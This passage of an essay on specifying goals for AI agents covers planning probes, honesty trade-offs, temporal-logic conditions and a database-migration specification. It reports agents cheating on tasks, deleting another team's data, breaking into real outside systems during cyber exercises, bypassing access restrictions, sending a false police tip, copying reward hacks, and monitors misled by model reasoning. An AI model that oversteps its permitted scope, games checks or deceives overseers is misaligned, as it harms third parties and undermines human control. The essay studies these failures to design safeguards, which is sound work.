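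Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the model associates keys with progress in games, and that this sometimes competes with the goal in its instructions. The model has also just read that keys open doors, so it might take the key in case it turns out to be useful. The key would then still be a sub-goal, based on a poor guess about the grid.

### Looking for goals inside a model

Arghal and colleagues trained small classifiers, called probes, to read what the model represented from its internal activity. On grids with a goal but no keys, the probes recovered a rough map that correctly identified about 70% of the squares. The researchers then worked out the best moves on this map. On average, 57.9% of the model's moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the map. Many apparent failures to pursue the goal may therefore have come from errors in the model's internal map.

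Other probes tested for plans. The best one correctly predicted the model's next move 66.5% of the time from the model's activity after reasoning, compared with 25% for guessing. Using activity from before reasoning, the probe got the first five moves right in 7.3% of cases, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used simpler probes on an agent that plays Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. Those probes could identify which squares the agent planned to step on and which way it planned to push the boxes.

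A plan alone doesn't show which of its steps an agent wants for their own sake. "Get the key, then open the chest" is the same plan whether the agent cares only about the chest or about the key too. Researchers could learn more by altering the agent's representation of the key so that it no longer expects the key to open anything, then checking whether it still gets the key. Arghal and colleagues made a preliminary attempt to alter a language model's representation of its own location and the goal's. The model's choices changed only when they altered every layer at once, so they don't yet have a precise way to change one belief without changing anything else.

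## How to specify the objectives of planning agents

Researchers can't yet reliably tell which of a model's goals are terminal by looking inside it. People who give work to an AI agent therefore depend heavily on what they ask for, what they forbid and what they make impossible. Suppose an online shop wants an agent to move its orders from an old database to a new one. The manager has to decide what to state as the goal or as a condition, and what to leave to the agent.

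The substitution test helps choose the goal. If the orders appeared in the new database without anyone copying the tables, the shop would still have everything it wanted, so "copy every table" is the wrong goal. An agent could also achieve that goal by making copies that nobody can search. The shop would lose something it wanted if customers couldn't find their orders, so the goal should be a new database that customers and staff can use.

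Keeping customers' addresses private is better stated as a condition, because the manager only needs them to stay as private as they are now. The planner should make choices that have many acceptable answers, such as which table to copy first. A manager who fixes the order may rule out the best plan, or force the agent to undo work as in the three-block problem.

### Honesty as an end and as a means

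It is harder to decide whether an AI should value honesty for its own sake or be honest because that helps it achieve something else, and designers have reason to worry about both options.

Suppose an AI sells insurance and its objective combines honesty with profit. The designer then has to decide how much profit honesty is worth. If avoiding a lie counts for as much as $1,000 of profit, the AI will tell any lie that earns more than that. If it counts for a billion dollars, the AI may refuse to say anything it isn't sure of. Kindness, obedience and willingness to shut down each need a weight too, and if one weight is too low, the AI may sacrifice that quality to get more of the others.

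The designer could instead give the AI only the goal of long-term profit, and expect it to be honest because customers avoid dishonest sellers. Suppose a lie earns $50 now but loses $500 of later business if the customer finds out. Lying is then profitable whenever the chance of discovery is below 10%, so the AI will lie only to careless customers. The designer has to be sure that honesty will remain more profitable than lying in situations nobody has tested, including those that only a more capable AI could find or create.

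One reply is that an AI with exactly the right goal would lie only when lying led to the best outcome, for example to hide a refugee from a murderer, so it would sacrifice nothing that mattered more. But an AI with a slightly wrong goal would also lie whenever that served its goal. It might lie about having the right goal, so people couldn't tell the two AIs apart by asking them.

### Possible ways out

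If a designer ranked honesty above profit instead of giving each a weight, profit would almost never affect the AI's choices. It would matter only when two plans were equally honest, and two plans are hardly ever exactly equal. If one plan has a 0.0010% chance of leading to a false statement and another has a 0.0011% chance, the AI must choose the first even if the second earns a million dollars more.

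A threshold solves this problem. The designer can treat all plans with less than a 1% chance of a false statement as honest enough, and let the AI choose among them by profit. However, the AI may then choose plans close to that limit because they earn slightly more. If it accepts a 0.9% chance in each of 1,000 conversations, it will make about nine false statements.

It seems better to treat lies and mistakes separately. Nobody can avoid every mistake, so the limit on mistakes has to be above zero. But an AI can always avoid stating what it believes to be false, if only by declining to answer, so a rule against such statements can be absolute without paralysing the AI. The rule doesn't exclude misleading truths, such as a seller's claim that no customer has ever complained when the business opened yesterday. It also doesn't stop an AI that readily believes whatever suits its task from telling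 people things that are badly wrong.

The designer can also make honesty useful as a means. In the example above, if the shop checks conversations at random and catches 15% of lies, lying to careless customers no longer helps the AI achieve its goal. The AI will then lie only if both the condition and the checks fail. But the checks won't help if the AI can tell which conversations they cover.

A more basic problem is that training may not produce an absolute condition. Developers can reward honest answers and penalise lies, but the AI may learn only a strong preference for honesty, which a large enough gain can still outweigh. Enforcing conditions from outside the AI is therefore safer where possible. An agent without permission to delete the old database can't delete it to save time, whatever it values. Nobody can enforce honesty this way, so it will still depend on the AI's own goals.

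### Writing goals in temporal logic

Conditions often concern the order of events, which is easy to describe badly in ordinary language. Linear temporal logic is a notation for stating what must be true at different moments. Each formula is either true or false of a whole run. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) uses this notation to define goals for agents, building sequences of sub-goals from the operators "eventually" and "next". The standard notation also has "always", which maintenance conditions need, and "until".

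The shop could write part of its task as

□ readable ∧ (¬switched U checked) ∧ ◇ switched.

Here "readable" means that customers can look up their orders, "checked" means that someone has compared the new database with the old one, and "switched" means that the shop is using the new database. The symbols have the following meanings:

- □ means "always", so □ readable is true only if customers can look up their orders at every moment.
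- ∧ means "and", so all three parts must be true.
- ¬ means "not".
- U means "until". The shop must not have switched at any moment before the check, and the check must happen at some point.
- ◇ means "eventually", so the shop must switch at some point.

The table applies the three parts to four runs.

| What the agent does | □ readable | ¬switched U checked | ◇ switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies, checks, switches | True | True | True |
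| Copies, switches, checks | True | False | True |
| Locks customers out, copies, checks, switches | False | True | True |
| Copies, checks, stops | True | True | False |

The version with "until" rules out switching before checking, but the simpler formula ◇(checked ∧ ◇ switched) does not. The simpler formula requires only that the check eventually happens and that the shop has switched then or later. An agent that switched on Monday and checked on Tuesday would satisfy it, because the shop would still be using the new database on Tuesday.

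Even a correct formula can leave an agent with bad incentives. "Eventually" has no deadline, so an agent can put off the switch every week without clearly violating the formula. With "always", if customers lose access for one second, □ readable is false for the whole run, whatever the agent does later. An agent that cares only about satisfying the formula then has no reason to restore access. The shop needs to add a deadline and specify what the agent should do after a violation.

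Objectives that offer alternatives also need care. Richens and colleagues describe a maintenance robot that must fix a machine or alert an engineer, and measure its performance by the probability that it does at least one. Suppose it has time for only one, and would succeed at the repair 80% of the time and at alerting an engineer 95% of the time. The best policy by this measure is always to try to alert an engineer. An owner who wants the robot to attempt repairs has to state that preference separately.

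Their main result is that any agent good enough at such goals must have learned a model of its environment. They show how to recover this model from the agent's choices, with an error in each probability of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

P is the true probability that an action has a certain result, n is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequences the agent can handle, and δ limits how far the agent's success rate falls short of the best possible. If n is 101 and δ is 0, the error is at most about 0.07 when P is 0.5. When P is 0.001, the limit is about 0.0045, more than four times P.

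An agent can therefore be very good at long tasks without having learned much about rare accidents. The proof also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, which excludes irreversible damage. An agent's success at ordinary tasks is thus a poor reason to let it judge small risks of permanent loss.

### A specification for moving a database

A formula covers only the timing of the move, so the manager also needs to say how good the result must be and what the agent may use. Suppose the staff make a backup on Friday evening and the move must be finished by Sunday morning. A full specification might look like this.

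| Part | Instruction | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | By 6 a.m. on Sunday, customers and staff can use the new database for all orders. Among plans that meet every condition, choose the one that takes the least staff time. | The agent makes copies nobody can use, or keeps postponing the switch. |
| Minimum result | Every order in Friday's backup, and every later order, appears exactly once in the new database with the correct customer, items and price. | The agent finishes quickly by leaving out difficult records. |
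| Service throughout | Customers can always look up existing orders. New orders may pause for at most ten minutes in total. | The agent closes the shop all weekend because copying is easier that way. |
| Way back throughout | The agent can't change the backup, and staff can return to the old database within 30 minutes. | A mistake becomes permanent. |
| Scope throughout | Use only the two databases and the accounts on the attached list. Everything else is off limits, even if you can reach it. | The agent borrows another account or enters another system to get past an obstacle. |
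| Checks throughout | Don't change any tests, logs or alarms. | The agent makes a bad copy pass. |
| No acceptable plan | Keep the shop on the old database and report which conditions conflict and what you tried. This is an acceptable result. | The agent breaks a condition because it has no other way to finish. |

The exact wording of the minimum result matters. If it covered "every order in the old database", the agent could meet it by deleting awkward orders from that database before copying the rest. Friday's backup is a safer standard because the agent can't change it. Counting the orders wouldn't be enough, since a thousand blank records would offset a thousand missing ones in the total.

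When a small risk is hard to measure, it is often more practical to require that people can undo the damage. If the manager added a requirement that the move succeed with a probability of at least 99%, the staff would need 299 successful rehearsals in a row to support that figure with the usual 95% confidence, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. But they can test in an afternoon whether they can return to the old database within 30 minutes.

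Each sub-task also has to leave the next one with what it needs.

| Sub-task | What it must hand on | What could otherwise go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Back up the orders | A backup that staff have successfully restored on another machine | Nobody can read the backup when the shop needs it. |
| Build the new tables | Tables that accept every existing value, including missing dates and very long names | Copying stops halfway, or names lose their last letters. |
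| Copy the orders | All orders up to a recorded time, and a list of every change since then | Orders that arrive during copying disappear. |
| Compare the databases | A list of all differences, from an agent that did none of the copying | The copying agent repeats its own mistakes when it checks. |
| Switch the shop over | A working new database, and an old one that still receives every new order | Going back to the old database would lose the latest orders. |

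The sub-goal "the copying is done" can be true in a state that makes the next step fail, as "B on C" can in the three-block problem. Every sub-task must meet all the conditions on scope and checks, but the sub-tasks share the ten-minute pause, so if copying takes six minutes, only four are left for the switch.

Before the switch, the agent can safely stop because the shop still works on the old database. Halfway through, some of the shop's software may be using the old database and some the new one, so stopping there could be the worst choice. The agent should instead switch back to the old database, or call the engineer on duty if switching back would lose new orders.

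An agent whose reports of failure are accepted might give up at the first difficulty, like a robot that always fetches the engineer. The manager can discourage this by valuing a completed move more highly than a report of failure and having someone check the report. But the conditions must remain limits and not become part of the score. Suppose a completed move scored 10, an honest report 4 and a broken condition 0. The agent would choose a plan that either succeeded or broke a condition over reporting failure whenever the plan's chance of success was above 40%.

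The specification still won't cover everything. Adding old orders to the new database might automatically send every customer another confirmation email, and nobody has written a condition about email. Before the agent starts, the manager can reduce this risk by having it list every effect it expects outside the two databases.

### How current agents fare

Current AI agents often break conditions like these. The UK's AI Security Institute reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it found cheating in all its tests of what models can do. The best recent comparison is *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety company Gray Swan launched in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks.

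*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test of whether agents cheat, with 25 scenarios in 11 environments. Gray Swan ran each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, crossing a forbidden boundary, and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in file storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. A person would probably have understood without being told that the other team's files were off limits.

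The table shows the share of runs in which some of the models cheated. The figures for Claude and Grok come from *AI 作弊率测试出炉* on the Chinese financial news site 东方财富网 (2026).

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
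| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The differences are large even between models from the same developer. At these rates, a company that gave an agent a thousand similar tasks could expect about 8 cases of cheating from the best model and 628 from the worst, though its tasks might offer more or fewer opportunities to cheat than Gray Swan's scenarios.

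The evidence about everyday use is less reliable. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* lists 3,607 public complaints about AI agents, sorted into categories by a language model. About 43% involve agents that did more than users wanted, and 17% involve destructive actions. Nobody has verified the complaints, and people rarely post about agents that behave well, so the collection gives examples of what can go wrong but can't be used to estimate how often it does.

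Anthropic's reports from September and October 2026 describe more serious cases. In September, Anthropic assessed four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but they did have it because the test environment was set up incorrectly. They were not told which systems they were allowed to enter. Anthropic found that the models pursued their tasks recklessly and tended to interpret evidence in whatever way let them continue. It found no sign that they had any goal beyond the assigned task.

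Follow-up experiments suggest that stating the permitted scope explicitly might have helped. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise. When Anthropic reran parts of the task with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

But Claude Mythos 5 kept describing its surroundings as a simulation despite strong evidence that they were real. Making the evidence clearer hardly changed what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. A condition such as "don't harm real systems" gives little protection if the agent can persuade itself that the systems aren't real. When other copies of Mythos 5 saw single pieces of the evidence without the rest of the task, they were much more likely to recognise them as signs of a real system. That is a good reason to have a separate agent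 compare the two databases.

Automatic monitors can have the same weakness. A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning persuaded it too. In tests, Anthropic's new monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught such behaviour.

In another of the four incidents, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic also built a test that could only be solved by going outside the permitted systems. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models correctly described the environment as simulated before taking any harmful action, so they might behave differently when the harm is real.

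Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a similar exercise in which the testers had deliberately allowed internet access. Mythos 5 exceeded the intended limits in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes behaviour that was less severe and had little effect on the outside world. In some cases, Claude bypassed a restriction to get data that required payment or an access code, or used other web services to get around limits on its own tools. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that in another case, a Claude model sent a local police department a false tip about a homicide. Anthropic responded by restricting some types of internet access during testing.

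An agent that meets a restriction may not know whether it is deliberate or a fault. The shop's manager could therefore add an instruction to treat every restriction as deliberate until a person says otherwise. Clearer instructions help, but they are not enough. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports that strict prohibitions reduced the cheating rate of 22 models on cybersecurity tasks from 33.0% to 8.5%.

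### Conditions that get lost in delegation

The risk may be greater when the agent divides a task among other agents. The agent that copies the orders may receive only "copy these tables by midnight", without the ten-minute limit or the list of accounts. Nobody seems to have published a study of how often agents drop conditions when they delegate.

Small losses at each handover could add up to a serious problem. Suppose a task has ten conditions and three handovers, and each condition has a 99% chance of surviving each handover. If the losses are independent, the chance that all ten survive is 0.99³⁰, or about 74%. The manager can avoid most of this risk by attaching the original list of conditions to every sub-task, so that no agent has to summarise it for the next.

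The closest evidence concerns agents that share their work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with six models and 20,111 agents. When agents learned that the team would accept any work that passed the visible tests, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see anyone else's work. Passing the tests was meant only to show that the work was good, but it had become the goal for these agents.

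Cheating then spread, and 94% of agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated. Rejecting the cheat did little to prevent this, since most agents copied one labelled "rejected", and 34% still cheated after an AI reviewer had turned it down. On a different problem with no shared record, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

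These agents worked side by side, so Vaid's results don't show what happens when one agent gives orders to another. The results do suggest that agents may learn what is acceptable from examples as well as instructions. If one agent skips comparing the databases and nobody objects, the next may conclude that the comparison is optional. Attaching the conditions to every sub-task might therefore not be enough. The shop should also remove rejected work from the shared record so other agents can't copy it.

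### Whether instrumental goals can be eliminated

Even the best current agents sometimes cheat, which might suggest that agents will always form harmful sub-goals. In *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals*, Willem Fourie defends the related view that people should manage instrumental goals as features of AI systems rather than try to eliminate them as failures.

The argument relies on what Aristotle called hypothetical necessity. If there is to be a house, there must be bricks and beams in a suitable arrangement. The builder's end makes the bricks necessary, though nothing in their nature aims at a house. Fourie regards AI systems as artefacts whose ends likewise come from outside, through design, training and use. If such a system has to pursue an end for a long time where resources are scarce, acquiring resources may become necessary even if nobody listed it as a sub-goal.

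Other instrumental behaviour comes about by accident. In Aristotle's example, a man goes to market to buy vegetables and happens to meet a debtor, who pays him back. The September incidents are a modern case, since an exercise in breaking into computers coincided with a faulty network setting. Designers can't foresee every such coincidence or remove behaviour that an end makes necessary, so Fourie concludes that neither type of behaviour can be fixed like a software bug. Designers should instead shape the system's ends, limits and surroundings so that the resulting behaviour stays acceptable.

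The database example supports part of this. No agent can move the orders without access to both databases, so eliminating the sub-goal of getting access would make the task impossible. The list of permitted accounts manages this sub-goal by limiting how the agent may pursue it.

But hypothetical necessity covers fewer sub-goals than the argument requires. Moving the database requires access, but not somebody else's password or ten spare servers. These might help, but the agent can still finish if the manager rules them out. In planning terms, only access is a landmark. Most of the power-seeking that worries alignment researchers is more like the password, because it is useful for many goals but necessary for few.

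Whether a sub-goal is necessary also depends on what counts as success. In Anthropic's test with no permitted solution, an agent could solve the task only by breaking the limits. If an honest report of failure had also been an acceptable result, breaking them would not have been necessary. Fourie could accept this as an example of shaping the system's ends, but the designer would then have eliminated a harmful sub-goal rather than just managing it.

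The cheating rates also suggest that technical work can do a lot. Gray Swan gave the models the same scenarios, and their rates ranged from 0.8% to 62.8%, so the task and the surroundings can't explain the behaviour on their own. Fourie could fairly answer that training imposes ends too, so differently trained models have different ends. But that means better training can remove much of the unwanted behaviour. The case for management is that every model in the table still cheated some of the time.

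Fourie admits that there is little empirical evidence about the risks of instrumental goals. The 2026 incidents add some, but they show agents using harmful means to finish an assigned task, not gathering power for whatever they might want later.

Fourie suggests shortening the period over which an agent plans, so that it has less need to acquire resources or keep itself running. This could backfire. An agent that plans only an hour ahead has little reason to hoard servers, but it also has no reason to keep a backup that nobody will need until tomorrow. Fourie also suggests limiting the actions available to the agent, which seems more dependable. An agent without permission to delete the backup cannot delete it, however far ahead it plans.
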